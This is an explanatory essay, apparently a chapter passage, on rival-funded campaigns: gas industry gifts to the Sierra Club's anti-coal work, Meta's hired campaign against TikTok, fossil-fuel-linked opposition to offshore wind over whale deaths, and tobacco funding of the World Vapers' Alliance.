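The coal industry and Entergy paid for campaigns that played down worries about their own plans. A company can also pay to raise worries about a competitor's product, and exposing such a campaign might lead people to dismiss a real danger as a sales tactic. Between 2007 and 2010, the head of a gas company and his associates secretly gave about $26 million to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, for its campaign against coal. In 2022 the Washington Post revealed that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was paying a consulting firm to turn the public against TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. People with nothing to gain from either company's sales were also worried about coal pollution and TikTok.

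### Why the Sierra Club took the money

The Sierra Club began its Beyond Coal campaign in 2002 to stop companies building coal-fired power plants. Most scientists thought gas had a much smaller carbon footprint than coal and polluted the air far less, according to Time's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry*, the February 2012 article that exposed the gas industry's gifts to the Club. The Club's board had decided that gas, though "far from ideal", might be needed while wind and solar power grew. Many environmentalists called gas a "bridge fuel" for this reason.

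The Sierra Club received its first gifts linked to Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's largest gas producers, in 2007. Michael Brune, who became the Club's executive director in 2010, explained in the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy* that the two sides "shared at least one common purpose", moving the country away from coal. Aubrey McClendon, Chesapeake's chief executive, also had a commercial motive, because he knew that fewer new coal plants meant more demand for his gas (Martin, 2016). In about 2008 he told shareholders that Chesapeake had made "new friends" among environmental organisations and would work with them where interests "might be aligned", according to Eilperin and Mufson (2012), in *Alliance between Natural Gas Industry, Environmental Groups Fractures*.

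The Club kept the donor's name secret, as it did for many gifts. In 2009 its executive director, Carl Pope, travelled with McClendon to promote gas over coal. Members who saw Pope on those trips could not have known that McClendon was also paying for the Club's work.

### How the gifts ended

Meanwhile, drilling companies were expanding their use of fracking, which pumps water and chemicals into rock to release gas. Members who lived near the wells worried about their drinking water, and in October 2009 the Club's New York chapter called for a ban. Burger, who helped lead the chapter's work on gas, recalled in *Fracking* (2012) that national leaders told the chapter that its resolution contradicted Club policy and that it should not discuss the ban in public. Burger began to suspect that something was wrong.

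Brune took over in March 2010 and, within two days, called a meeting with delegates from New York and Pennsylvania. That August he persuaded the board to stop taking money from the gas industry and all fossil fuel companies and executives. The Club gave up a further $30 million in promised gifts, although its income from dues and donations had fallen from $56 million to $39 million the year before (Barringer, 2012, *Answering For Taking a Driller's Cash*).

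The Club kept the gifts secret for another eighteen months. In May 2011 Brune assured Lisa Wright, a New York activist who had become suspicious, that "we do not receive any money" from McClendon or Chesapeake. A few days before the Time article, a reporter asked the Club about the gifts, and two West Virginia members asked Brune. He replied that the Club did not and would not take gas money. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don’t Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012) says the reporter then asked whether it had ever done so, and got no answer until the Time article was out. Brune's statements were literally true, but they misled people who wanted to know about past gifts. He later said he had realised the information would be controversial and had chosen to change the Club's policies first.

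### What members and anti-fracking groups said

Many members felt betrayed. "How do you hide $25 million?" asked Kate Bartholomew, a leader of the New York chapter, in a Politico interview quoted in Global Energy Monitor's *Sierra Club*. The Club's magazine had once called the ecologist Sandra Steingraber "the new Rachel Carson", and she asked the Club to find another writer for that title. In an open letter published by Common Dreams (2012), she accused the national Club of giving political cover to the gas industry.

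Others were more forgiving. Jim Sconyers, one of the two West Virginians Brune had misled days earlier, called the gifts a mistake but was willing to move on. Claire Sandberg of Water Defense, a New York group that opposed fracking, called the disclosure "a brave move". Both spoke to Politico, whose article Eye on Miami (2012) reprinted. Burger wrote that many members who had suspected the truth were relieved, though he thought the national Club still had "a long way to go to restore trust". Another New York member said in a Sierra Club (2012) newsletter that the Club's brand had "taken a hit" but that the chapter's own work was a good reason to stay.

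The critics were angry that the Club had been too friendly to gas, and none of those quoted here concluded that coal was cleaner than they had thought. McClendon had paid for criticism of coal, but the exposure of his funding mainly discredited the Club's earlier praise of gas. However, activists who already opposed fracking are not typical of the public and had no reason to defend coal.

### Gas policy after the exposure

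The Club had already begun to change its position on gas. Burger credited this to Brune's 2010 meeting with the chapters, after which the Club stopped calling gas "clean" and removed "bridge" fuel from its energy policy. In May 2012, three months after the Time article, it announced a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas. *Natural Gas Puts Greens in Tough Spot* (Sheppard, 2012) reported that the new campaign had five staff, compared with 150 working on coal. The board later opposed all fracking. Local members had started the change while the Club was still receiving the money, though exposure may have sped it up.

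It is less clear whether the money delayed that change. The order to keep quiet about the New York resolution looks suspicious, and so do Pope's trips with McClendon. But many environmental groups also tolerated gas at the time. The Environmental Defense Fund, which says it accepts no donations from corporate partners, still favoured regulating fracking over banning it in 2012. The American Lung Association had also taken Chesapeake's money, yet it urged the government to make gas drillers cut their methane emissions (Drajem, 2012, *Sierra Club Spurns $30 Million Gift as Fracking Turns Toxic*). The money probably did not create the Club's view of gas, though it may have made leaders slower to listen to members who disagreed.

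### Whether the case against coal lost ground

Regulators still acted against coal after the Time article. A month later, in March 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency announced emissions rules that, according to Sheppard, meant companies would build no new coal plants in the United States. Companies were already choosing gas because it was getting cheaper, so the rules are weak evidence about the Club's influence. But they suggest that the agency's case against coal did not depend on the Club's reputation.

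The largest known donor to the Sierra Club's coal campaign, Beyond Coal, also stayed. In July 2011 the charity of Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, pledged $50 million over four years, nearly twice what the gas interests had given. The pledge came before the gas funding became public, so it is not evidence that new donors were undeterred. But Beyond Coal was still the Club's largest expense in 2015, according to InfluenceWatch, a site critical of the Club.

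Members did not leave in large numbers either. Paid membership had already fallen from 714,000 in 2005 to 616,000 by late 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club leader departs amid discontent over group’s direction*. *Growing the Green Giant* (Coley and Schachle, 2021) found that membership stayed fairly steady for the rest of Barack Obama's presidency, and the Club reported more than 750,000 members in 2017. The study linked the Club's growth since 1960 to rising carbon emissions and Republican presidents, but did not test the effect of the gas gifts. Some members may have left in disgust while others joined for unrelated reasons.

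These figures cover people who already supported the Club, so they cannot show whether other Americans became more doubtful about the dangers of coal. In its immediate response, the coal industry made little effort to create such doubt. Luke Popovich of the National Mining Association told Politico that the Club had "some explaining to do" and that its alliance with Chesapeake had hurt renewable energy, which could not compete with cheap gas.

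### Meta's campaign against TikTok

TikTok worried Meta because it was attracting young people. Facebook's researchers said in a leaked internal report from 2021 that teenagers were spending two to three times as long on TikTok as on Instagram. Meta hired Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that later worked on campaigns about artificial intelligence. The Washington Post described the firm's internal e-mails on 30 March 2022, in a story that the Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022).

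A director at the firm wrote that it needed to tell people that "TikTok is the real threat" because it was foreign-owned and shared teenagers' data. Another employee offered a "bonus point" for suggesting that officials should not focus on the bills then under discussion, some of which threatened Meta. The firm contracted with dozens of local public relations companies to place opinion articles and suggest stories to reporters. Its staff wanted to be "hands off" in one of the channels they used to reach reporters, which would have made Meta's role harder to see.

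On 12 March the Denver Post printed a letter from a "concerned" "new parent", which the firm had helped to arrange. The letter said that TikTok harmed children's mental health, raised fears about data collection by China, and praised Colorado's attorney general for joining an investigation of the app. The Washington Post did not say that the parent was invented. If the parent was real and sincere, the letter differed from the forged letters that Bonner & Associates sent to Congress, but readers still did not know that a competitor's consultants had helped to place it.

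Some of the stories the firm promoted were wrong about TikTok. It kept a document called "Bad TikTok Clips" with links to local news reports, and urged its partners to promote similar stories locally. One report concerned "devious licks", a supposed challenge to vandalise schools. Anna Foley of the podcast company Gimlet found that the rumours had first spread on Facebook. Another report concerned a "Slap a Teacher" challenge, which did not exist on TikTok. That rumour had also started on Facebook, so Meta was paying the firm to blame a competitor for a false story from Meta's own platform.

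Meta spokesman Andy Stone defended the campaign, saying that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny "consistent with their growing success". That principle is fair, and many of the firm's questions about TikTok's ownership and data practices were reasonable, but it does not justify spreading rumours or hiding who was asking for the scrutiny.

### A membership organisation and a hired firm

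The Sierra Club had opposed new coal plants for five years before its first gift from the gas industry, which is good evidence that McClendon's money enlarged an existing campaign instead of creating one. Readers of the Denver Post letter had no comparable history to go on and could not tell how many parents would have written without a consultant's help.

The Club's members could also hold its leaders to account by questioning Brune, voting for directors and pressing for a different gas policy. Parents who read the Denver letter had no such power over Targeted Victory or Meta. Because the Club had members, the exposure also hurt its volunteers, who had to defend themselves to their neighbours over a decision they had known nothing about, whereas the article mostly embarrassed a company that already had a poor reputation. Parents who had worried about TikTok on their own may also have lost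 some credibility, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Meta paid for the campaign against TikTok despite earlier embarrassments, which suggests that bad publicity is a weak deterrent. Facebook hired a public relations firm in 2011 to plant stories about Google's privacy practices, and another in 2018 to research its critics, including the financier George Soros. Both efforts became public (Associated Press, 2022), and the company's head of communications left after the second.

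### What happened to the concern about TikTok

Congress acted against TikTok even after Meta's campaign was exposed. A law passed in April 2024 required ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to sell the app's American business or have the app removed from American app stores. Congress cited national security, a concern that Targeted Victory had also promoted, though the e-mails do not show that the firm caused the law.

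Enforcement was much weaker than the law, which required ByteDance to sell TikTok by 19 January 2025 and allowed one 90-day extension. According to Movieguide's *How Americans’ Feelings About TikTok Ban Changed*, Donald Trump's administration extended the deadline again that June, to September, although the single extension had already been used. Americans were still using the app in March 2026, when *TikTok use grows as ban support falls* reported that its use was growing.

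The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they support a government ban on TikTok:

| Survey | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% | Not given | Not given |
| Early 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

The figures come from CBS News' *Half of Americans support a US ban on TikTok*, NewsNation's *Support for TikTok ban declining among US adults* and TechSpot, which reported Pew's results. NewsNation's summary did not include the autumn figures for opposition and doubt. The share of Americans who considered TikTok a national security threat also fell, from 59 per cent in 2023 to 49 per cent in 2025, according to Media Confidential's *Fewer Americans Now Support TikTok Ban* (2025).

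Meta's campaign does not explain the timing of the fall in support for a ban well. The polling series begins a year after the Washington Post story, when half of Americans still favoured a ban, so it cannot show whether support dropped in the weeks after the exposure. A sudden loss of trust in 2022 would not explain a gradual fall over the next two years. Most opponents told Pew that a ban would threaten free speech, and many people may have become less willing to lose the app as a ban became more likely.

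A ban on one foreign-owned app is also a poor measure of concern about children. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 9,750 adults in May and June 2026, nearly six in ten wanted to bar children under 16 from social media altogether, which would include Instagram as well as TikTok. The survey had no question about Meta's campaign, but worry about social media and children was widespread four years after the campaign was exposed.

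### Does a rival's money taint a true claim?

Rejecting the case against coal because McClendon paid for some of it would be the genetic fallacy. But there are better reasons to object to a rival's money. John Passacantando, a former head of Greenpeace in the United States, told Barringer that environmentalists "should never take money from polluters". One reason is that a gas company will pay someone to describe the pollution from coal, but not the leaks from its own wells. The resulting campaign may give the public a misleading comparison even if every sentence in it is true. Targeted Victory's employee wanted to use TikTok's faults the same way, to draw officials' attention away from Meta's.

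The usual reply is that rivals have good reason to find and publicise real faults. They know the industry, and they can afford to pay for work that the people who breathe the pollution cannot. Pope, Brune's predecessor, made a version of this argument when he told the Los Angeles Times that "some loss of flexibility" was worth risking for more influence. The former Club leader who wrote for Eye on Miami agreed that taking the gas money was not wrong, as long as the Club did not go easy on the gas industry in return.

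A rival's accusation deserves more belief when the rival has more to lose by making a false one. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 disputed products are dangerous. If companies fear lawsuits and ridicule, they might accuse their rivals in half of the dangerous cases and a tenth of the harmless ones. That gives 150 true accusations and 70 false ones, so an accusation should raise belief in the danger from 0.30 to about 0.68. If companies can instead make accusations through a concerned parent without revealing their own role, they might do so in half of the dangerous cases and 40 per cent of the harmless ones. That gives 150 true accusations and 280 false ones, so an accusation should raise belief only to about 0.35.

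The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how secrecy undermines the best defence of campaigns paid for by a rival. A company that openly accuses a competitor risks its reputation if the accusation is false, while a hidden accuser risks much less. Meta's spokesman could have asked in public whether TikTok was safe for children, and readers could have weighed the question knowing who was asking, but he would have found it harder to repeat the story about slapping teachers.

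Disclosing funding can also hurt a group. Ken Cook, the president of the Environmental Working Group, told Barringer that his organisation had accepted trial lawyers' money for research on asbestos litigation and had said so. "We took a hit from people for doing it," he said, and the research became "less newsworthy". If reporters ignore sound research because a group is honest about its funding, other groups have a reason to hide theirs.

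## Offshore wind and whale deaths: local opponents and fossil fuel funding

Fossil fuel companies stood to gain if offshore wind farms were stopped, much as gas producers did when the Sierra Club fought coal. Some of their money went to think tanks that helped local campaigners on the US east coast oppose wind projects. Many of the campaigners were residents and fishermen with their own objections, so this was not a fake campaign like the one in New Orleans, though critics often called it one. One of their most effective arguments was that the wind industry was killing whales, which biologists could check by examining the carcasses.

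### What killed the whales

Humpback whales began washing ashore unusually often from Maine to Florida in 2016. In December 2022 a wave of strandings began in New Jersey and New York, and opponents of offshore wind blamed the vessels surveying sites for wind farms (Saving Seafood, 2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) judged that coastal residents already had genuine concerns about sea views, local businesses and fishing, and that the dead whales gave interests aligned with fossil fuels an opening to dominate the debate.

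NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency responsible for marine mammals, knows of no link between large whale deaths and offshore wind activity. Its *Frequent Questions—Offshore Wind and Whales* explains that the sound equipment wind survey vessels use to map the seabed is generally quieter than the airguns used to search for oil and gas, and sends out a narrower beam at a higher frequency, so it might disturb whales over a far smaller area. The greatest human threats to large whales are collisions with vessels and entanglement in fishing gear, and rescue groups found signs of ship strikes on the dead humpbacks. The agency thinks more whales came close to New Jersey in 2023 because the population had grown and small fish were near the shore. The same fish attract anglers, so more boats were in the whales' way.

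The evidence is similar for the North Atlantic right whale, which is endangered, with about 350 left. Mark Baumgartner, a biologist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, traces the deaths of juveniles and adults to vessel strikes or fishing gear. Gear alone accounted for 65 per cent of the deaths, injuries and illnesses that NOAA documented between 2017 and 2023 (Lhowe, 2024, *Brown University paper finds that expertise from nationwide opponents of renewables offers*). Some of the fishing businesses that oppose wind farms therefore belong to an industry that poses a much better documented danger to whales than wind farms do.

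The agency cannot rule out every possible link. Its partners do not examine every carcass, and noise injuries are especially hard to find because parts of a whale's ear decompose within hours. Even when a vessel has clearly hit a whale, investigators usually can't identify the vessel. But humpback deaths began rising in 2016, the year developers installed the country's first offshore wind farm, and its five turbines off Rhode Island are very little development to blame for deaths from Maine to Florida.

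Regulators do recognise some risks. Survey noise may disturb whales while they migrate, feed or nurse. This is legally "Level B harassment", and developers need a permit for it. Legally, a "take" can be anything from disturbing an animal to killing it, so a permit for "takes" can sound like permission to kill. The agency has not authorised any wind developer to kill or seriously injure a whale. Extra vessel traffic is another risk, and the agency proposed a speed rule to protect right whales that would have covered many of the industry's vessels. People could reasonably ask wind developers to use slower ships and quieter equipment without claiming that surveys caused the strandings.

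Some opponents stuck to that claim despite contrary evidence. In early 2024, a right whale washed ashore with fishing rope embedded in its tail. According to the Conservation Law Foundation, which supports offshore wind, some people said without proof that somebody had planted the rope and that wind construction had killed the whale.

### What the Brown researchers mapped

In December 2023, Brown University's Climate and Development Lab, where students and academics study opposition to climate policy, published *Against the Wind*, by the students Isaac Slevin and William Kattrup and their professor, J. Timmons Roberts. *Against the Wind* maps 18 local groups and businesses, 14 think tanks that it describes as denying climate science, 8 coalitions, 11 other organisations and 16 individuals, according to WorkBoat, a commercial shipping trade magazine.

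Only some of the ties on the map were financial. The researchers found in tax filings that six donors, including two Koch foundations and a trade association of fuel manufacturers, had given $72.3 million to 17 think tanks in the network between 2017 and 2021. Others involved legal representation. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which had received more than $6.6 million from the Koch foundations, was suing on behalf of six fishing businesses to stop Vineyard Wind, a project off Massachusetts. A tie could also be a shared leader, a speaker at another group's event, or a think tank's article in a local Facebook group.

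The $72.3 million is a poor measure of spending against wind farms. It includes all the donors' gifts to think tanks, some of which had many other interests, over a period that ended a year before the wave of strandings. Green Oceans, the Rhode Island group that the lab studied most closely, did not form until January 2023. WorkBoat's summary, that $72 million was "channeled" into the opposition movement, overstates what the tax records show.

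Residents could also fund a think tank's work. The Caesar Rodney Institute, a libertarian think tank in Delaware that receives money from the fuel industry, says it set up Save Our Beach View as a special project funded entirely by local beach property owners. It then formed the American Coalition for Ocean Protection, which brought think tanks together with local groups. David Stevenson, who led that work, wrote that he was "proud" to oppose offshore wind and that the coalition left each member to choose its own actions. He was open about his role, but someone who met only the local group might not have known about it.

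The lab warned that the map was an early phase of work by undergraduates. It also amended the report after the writer Michael Shellenberger complained that his organisation had no ties to the nuclear industry beyond e-mail correspondence. A later peer-reviewed paper by the lab put more emphasis on "information subsidies", the talking points, expertise and contacts that local campaigners receive without being given money. *Perceived misinformation in offshore wind* (Howley, Smythe and colleagues, 2025) summarises that paper as concluding that the local groups were not simply astroturfed.

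Information subsidies still affect how much weight a crowd of objectors deserves. Fifty residents who all took the whale claim from the same think tank give an official only one piece of evidence for it. Amanda Barker, who works for a pro-wind group in Rhode Island, told Lhowe that she heard identical language from Massachusetts to New Jersey. That fits a common source, but neighbours and Facebook groups also copy one another. A resident's objection to losing a sea view doesn't depend on anyone else's information, so a shared source for the whale claim is no reason to discount it.

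### "We've never taken a dime"

Local groups responded mostly to the suggestion that they took fossil fuel money. Save Long Beach Island, in New Jersey, accused the researchers of "spreading lies" about fossil fuel funding, and Roberts replied that they had never said the group received any. The Responsible Offshore Development Alliance, a fishing association, told WorkBoat that all its advocacy money came from within the fishing industry. Green Oceans told Lhowe, "We've never taken a dime from the fossil fuel industry," and said all its funding came from ordinary supporters. The group raised $550,000 in 2023 and spent $318,000 on legal fees. The Brown paper did not identify the donors.

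Other critics had gone further than the lab, which made the denials easier. Three months before *Against the Wind* appeared, Minot (2023) told readers of the Sierra Club's New Jersey chapter, in *Opposition to Offshore Wind Is Not Grassroots*, that the campaign had not started with concerned citizens. A Rhode Island union leader called Green Oceans "provocateurs engaged by the fossil fuel industry". The lab's researchers were not always careful either. According to Friedman (2025), in *Law Firm Pressures Brown University to Erase Research on Anti-Wind Groups*, they placed Green Oceans in "a fossil-fuel-funded disinformation network", which many readers would take to mean that Green Oceans itself had fossil fuel money.

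Green Oceans also complained that the authors had never contacted it and had ignored wind developers' own links to fossil fuels. The second complaint has some basis, since the French oil company TotalEnergies planned wind farms off New Jersey, New York and North Carolina. But the group's spokesman went too far when he told Friedman that it had no association with conservative political groups. Its founder had given a long interview to the media arm of a conservative Rhode Island think tank, and its lawyers at Marzulla Law had close ties to the conservative legal movement.

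On 11 August 2025 Marzulla Law demanded that Brown retract three publications about Green Oceans. The Brown Daily Herald obtained the letter, in which the firm said it was preparing reports to the university's funders, including the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (*Law firm threatens Brown's funding over research about anti-offshore wind groups*, 2025). Only weeks earlier, Brown had made a deal with the Trump administration to restore its federal research money. The lab was privately funded, so the threat mainly concerned the rest of the university.

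Green Oceans argued that the publications had hurt its fundraising and that others had used them to exclude it from public forums. Roberts doubted the harm, noting that the group had raised hundreds of thousands of dollars. Neither could show how much it would have raised without the publications. Brown's spokesman defended academic freedom without commenting directly on the demands. Roberts told PEN America that he had received threatening letters before. He hurried out a report on the opponents' lawyers, with Marzulla Law as its main example, and the Climate and Development Lab (2025) released it less than two weeks after the letter.

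### What the polls show

New Jersey has the best polling, because pollsters there asked about offshore wind before and after the whale claim spread. The main results come from the Monmouth University Poll (2023) and two Stockton University publications, *Support in New Jersey for Offshore Wind Farms Drops* (2023) and *Offshore Wind Projects Have Stable Support but Not a Major Priority* (2024). In Rhode Island, Lavin (2024) reported two voter polls conducted after the Brown study came out.

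| Date | State | Pollster | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | New Jersey | Monmouth University Poll | 76% | 15% |
| September 2019 | New Jersey | Stockton University | 80% | Not given |
| August 2023 | New Jersey | Monmouth University Poll | 54% | 40% |
| September 2023 | New Jersey | Stockton University | 50% | 33% |
| June 2024 | Rhode Island | Barr Foundation | 70% | Not given |
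| September 2024 | Rhode Island | Rhode Island Current | Nearly 60% | 34% |
| October 2024 | New Jersey | Stockton University | 52% | 33% |

Monmouth polls had found support for offshore wind in New Jersey above 75 per cent in every survey since 2008, but it fell steeply between 2019 and 2023. In August 2023, 45 per cent of residents thought wind development was definitely or probably contributing to the whale strandings. Of these, 29 per cent favoured offshore wind, compared with 76 per cent of those who saw no connection. If both groups had supported it at the higher rate, total support would have been about 75 per cent, almost the same as in 2019.

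That calculation probably overstates the effect of the whale claim. Republican support fell from 69 to 28 per cent over the same four years, while Democratic support barely changed. Some people who had turned against wind for political reasons may then have been more willing to believe it killed whales.

An experiment in FDU Poll's *New Jersey Wants to Halt Development of Off-Shore Wind Farms* (2023) avoids this problem. In spring 2023, pollsters randomly gave 817 residents one of two questions. One said that dead whales and dolphins had washed up, that "no one is sure why", and that some people wanted to stop development until the cause was known. The other mentioned only a long-running controversy. Support for continuing development was 28 per cent among people whose question mentioned the deaths and 42 per cent among the rest. The gap was 24 points among Democrats and 12 points among Republicans,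 only 27 per cent of whom supported continuing when the question didn't mention the deaths.

The poll question told people that "no one is sure why" the whales were dying, although the press release says it told them there was no known link to offshore wind. The question's wording is much less reassuring than what NOAA had found. So the experiment shows that raising the deaths as an unsolved mystery reduces support for offshore wind, but not whether the agency's evidence would have restored it. The pollsters also did not mention think tanks or their donors. They could easily have tested whether this information changes people's views by adding a sentence about it to some versions of the question.

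### Opponents, undecided residents and officials after the study

*Against the Wind* was published between Stockton's 2023 and 2024 polls, which found little change in support or opposition. The first poll covered all adults and the second only registered voters, so the comparison could hide a small change. In 2024, 51 per cent of opponents gave the environment or marine life as their main reason. The study had not persuaded many of them to drop that concern, if they had heard of it.

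The Rhode Island polls show even less about exposure. Support was lower in September 2024 than in June, but in between, a turbine blade broke off at Vineyard Wind and littered Nantucket's beaches, and the pollsters used different questions. The killing of whales was still the most common reason opponents wrote in. The Barr Foundation's poll also found that 75 per cent of voters in Connecticut and 77 per cent in Massachusetts backed a joint expansion of offshore wind with Rhode Island, according to the Climate Advocacy Lab. Without comparable surveys from before the strandings, those figures can't show whether support fell there as it did in New Jersey.

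Officials who opposed wind had reasons that the study did not address. Maryland Matters' *Wind and whales* reported that Andy Harris, a Republican congressman from Maryland, called for a moratorium as soon as a dead whale appeared on the state's coast, and that NOAA's statement did not satisfy him. The Climate and Development Lab counted 441 claims about the drawbacks of offshore wind and renewable energy in congressional records from the first half of 2023. That was before the study, and without a later count it is unclear whether members of Congress became more careful.

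The courts had already begun ruling against opponents. A federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed a Nantucket group's case about whales and Vineyard Wind in May 2023, and an appeals court agreed in April 2024. Also in 2024, a Rhode Island judge and a federal court found that Green Oceans lacked standing, the direct stake in a dispute needed to sue. These decisions, which Lhowe lists, depended on what the law required and who could sue, not on who funded the groups.

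Federal policy then changed in the opponents' favour. In January 2025 the new Trump administration temporarily withdrew the outer continental shelf from offshore wind leasing. In August it halted Revolution Wind, a $4 billion project off Rhode Island that was 80 per cent complete, citing unspecified concerns. Green Oceans filed a court memorandum supporting the halt and, according to e-mails that Politico obtained, advised senior Interior Department officials on how to cancel leases. In March 2026 the department agreed to pay TotalEnergies about $1 billion to abandon its three wind farms, as Current Climate's *Trump Hates Offshore Wind. Republicans Don’t* (2026) reported. Donald Trump had disparaged wind power since failing to stop a wind farm within sight of one of his Scottish golf courses. He did not need a think tank or a residents' group to persuade him, so exposing the groups' connections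 could do little to change the policy.

### Did the charge harden opponents?

Green Oceans became more combative towards the researchers, moving from complaints to demands that journals remove the work, and then to a threat involving Brown's funders. But it had sued over Revolution Wind in June 2023, six months before *Against the Wind*, so the study did not create its opposition to wind farms. The lab had already criticised the state's wind opponents in April 2023, so it is hard to separate the effect of the accusation from the group's original purpose.

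There is no sign that opposition has hardened among the wider public. In October 2024, 24 per cent of New Jersey voters strongly opposed offshore wind, and Stockton's pollsters described opinion as stable since the previous year. But a poll of all voters would miss a change among a few hundred activists, and nobody surveyed those activists before and after critics called them astroturf.

The accusation of fossil fuel funding probably did more harm by shifting attention away from what was killing the whales. As far as anyone has shown, Green Oceans could truthfully deny taking oil money, and its spokesman could tell Friedman that critics wanted to "discredit the messenger" and keep the public from hearing its concerns. He would have had a harder time answering the necropsy findings. Howley and colleagues interviewed people involved in planning two wind farms in 2023. They found that participants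 blamed both supporters and opponents for spreading misinformation, and that dealing with it took up time and undermined communication. Calling residents paid agents without evidence would have given them one more reason to distrust the industry's side.

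## Vaping: tobacco companies behind consumer groups

The World Vapers' Alliance campaigned in the name of people who use e-cigarettes, but unlike Green Oceans, it could not deny having taken money from the industry it helped. E-cigarettes, or vapes, heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, so users can inhale the drug without burning tobacco. The big tobacco companies sell vapes as well as cigarettes.

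Many parents and health officials fear that vapes addict young people who would otherwise have avoided nicotine. One in four American high school seniors had vaped in the previous month, more than double the number two years before, according to a survey reported by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED (2019). Other people, including some prominent doctors, fear that restricting vapes keeps smokers on cigarettes, because vapes become harder to buy or because smokers conclude that vapes are just as dangerous as cigarettes. Tobacco companies campaign on this second fear. Both fears may be justified, since a ban on sweet flavours could protect some teenagers and leave some adults smoking.

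Besides the National Smokers' Alliance, tobacco firms have used other "smokers' rights" groups since the 1990s to fight local bans on indoor smoking. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, an analysis of the industry's political methods, distinguishes recruiting a constituency from fabricating one. A group that promotes vaping can recruit more easily, because many former smokers sincerely believe that vapes saved their lives.

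### The World Vapers' Alliance

The alliance began in May 2020 as a project of the Consumer Choice Center, a lobbying organisation based in Washington. The Center grew out of Students for Liberty, a libertarian youth group heavily funded by the billionaire Charles Koch. The Center is a type of US nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so it could be a channel for dark money. It first described the alliance as an independent partner that it had given seed money, but later acknowledged setting it up.

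In November 2021 the French newspaper Le Monde and The Investigative Desk, a Dutch group of reporters, described the links between the alliance, the Center and the tobacco industry. Two months later the Daily Beast obtained internal e-mails. *Guess Who's Secretly Backing This 'Anti-Smoking' Vape Group* (Sollenberger and Bredderman, 2022) reported that a subcontractor had mentioned British American Tobacco (BAT), which makes Lucky Strike cigarettes and Vuse vapes, in a message about the alliance's advertising. An employee of Red Flag, a public relations firm that worked for both BAT and the Center, replied, "we don't mention BAT in correspondence with CCC on this campaign". Two people who had worked on the campaigns said anonymously that BAT "ran the show", reviewed the social media advertisements and discussed the work only in calls. They put the cost in the millions.

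Under a plan for the Netherlands, staff were to carry stationery in several sizes, colours and styles, so that supporters would produce "a wide array of seemingly organic letters". Staff would then check the letters and send them to politicians on a schedule. Sollenberger and Bredderman also reported that Red Flag worried about spending so much on advertising that the alliance would no longer look like a grassroots group.

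In its *Response to recent media coverage of the CCC's Harm Reduction work*, the Consumer Choice Center said that its funding from BAT was "not a secret" and that no donor directed its activities. It also said that it had never heard of the BAT official named in the article and that the anonymous critics were disgruntled former subcontractors. The alliance's director, Michael Landl, told the vaping news site Planet of the Vapes (2022) that anyone could read on the alliance's website that the Center funded it.

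A reader who went on from there to the Center's website could find BAT mentioned as a donor. But the alliance's site listed its partners without naming the company, and few people who saw a video or a campaign van would have looked further. The e-mail from Red Flag may also explain how both accounts could be true. If Red Flag kept BAT out of its correspondence with the Center, the Center's staff may never have dealt with the BAT official, even if he was approving advertisements through Red Flag.

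The claim that BAT was in control still depends mainly on unnamed sources. Another unnamed source gave The Times a similar account in 2023, according to Tobacco Tactics' *World Vapers' Alliance*, a profile by University of Bath researchers critical of the industry. That source said Red Flag briefed BAT executives on the campaign, and that BAT used the alliance because "nobody's going to listen to a tobacco company".

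Nobody has shown that the alliance invented its supporters, so it was a real campaign with hidden funding. The letter plan went further, because the varied stationery would have made letters collected by staff look unprompted.

### What exposure cost the alliance

The best-informed vapers learned little from the Daily Beast. Jim McDonald wrote in Vaping360's *Astroturf Vaping Group Exposed (For the Second Time)* that BAT's involvement was "the worst-kept secret in vaping". He said activist vapers in the United States, Britain and Europe already distrusted tobacco companies, partly because BAT's American subsidiary had urged regulators to adopt rules that would hurt independent vape shops. He thought this distrust was probably a major reason the alliance had only 20,000 members. The alliance later said more than 50,000 vapers were "fighting with us" but offered no evidence.

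Officials took longer to act. The staff of the European Union's register of lobbyists removed the Center in May 2022, after complaints and a quality check. The alliance joined the register that November. The staff suspended it in 2024 and removed it in late 2025. While suspended, it still presented a petition to the European Parliament in November 2024.

Exposure doesn't seem to have deterred donors. The Center received about $4.4 million in contributions in 2021, half of which it paid to Red Flag. Contributions rose to $6.3 million in 2024 and were $5.6 million in 2025, according to the tax returns summarised in Tobacco Tactics' *Consumer Choice Center*. The returns don't name the donors, and the Center also campaigns on food, technology and other subjects, so some of the growth may be unrelated to vaping.

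The Center's website also stopped mentioning BAT's support in early 2023, although the Center had cited that disclosure a year earlier to prove that it had no secret backers. BAT has declared its support for the Center on the EU register since February 2025, and now discloses more about it than the Center does.

### Groups that call themselves independent

About 68 million people worldwide were using e-cigarettes by 2020, according to an estimate in *Global survey of consumer organizations advocating for safer nicotine products*. Some of them have probably organised without a company's help. CASAA, an American consumer group, says it is one such organisation. In 2016 it publicly identified the company behind a pro-vaping website called 95 Percent and advised vapers to stay away. Imperial Brands' vaping subsidiary, Fontem Ventures, had hired a public relations firm to create the site, which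 invited vapers to share their stories and contact details without disclosing the company's role. The project soon collapsed.

Critics of the industry put CASAA in the same category as the fronts anyway. *Characterizing Vaping Industry Political Influence and Mobilization on Facebook* studied the California pages of CASAA and a trade association, treated both as channels of industry influence, and judged it likely that similar groups elsewhere had ties to industry employees. CASAA does accept money from anyone. McDonald argues that genuine consumer groups don't let tobacco donors set their agenda, but he is a CASAA board member and not a neutral source. The 95 Percent episode is better evidence of independence, because a group taking instructions from tobacco companies would have had little reason to wreck one company's campaign unless it was working for a competitor.

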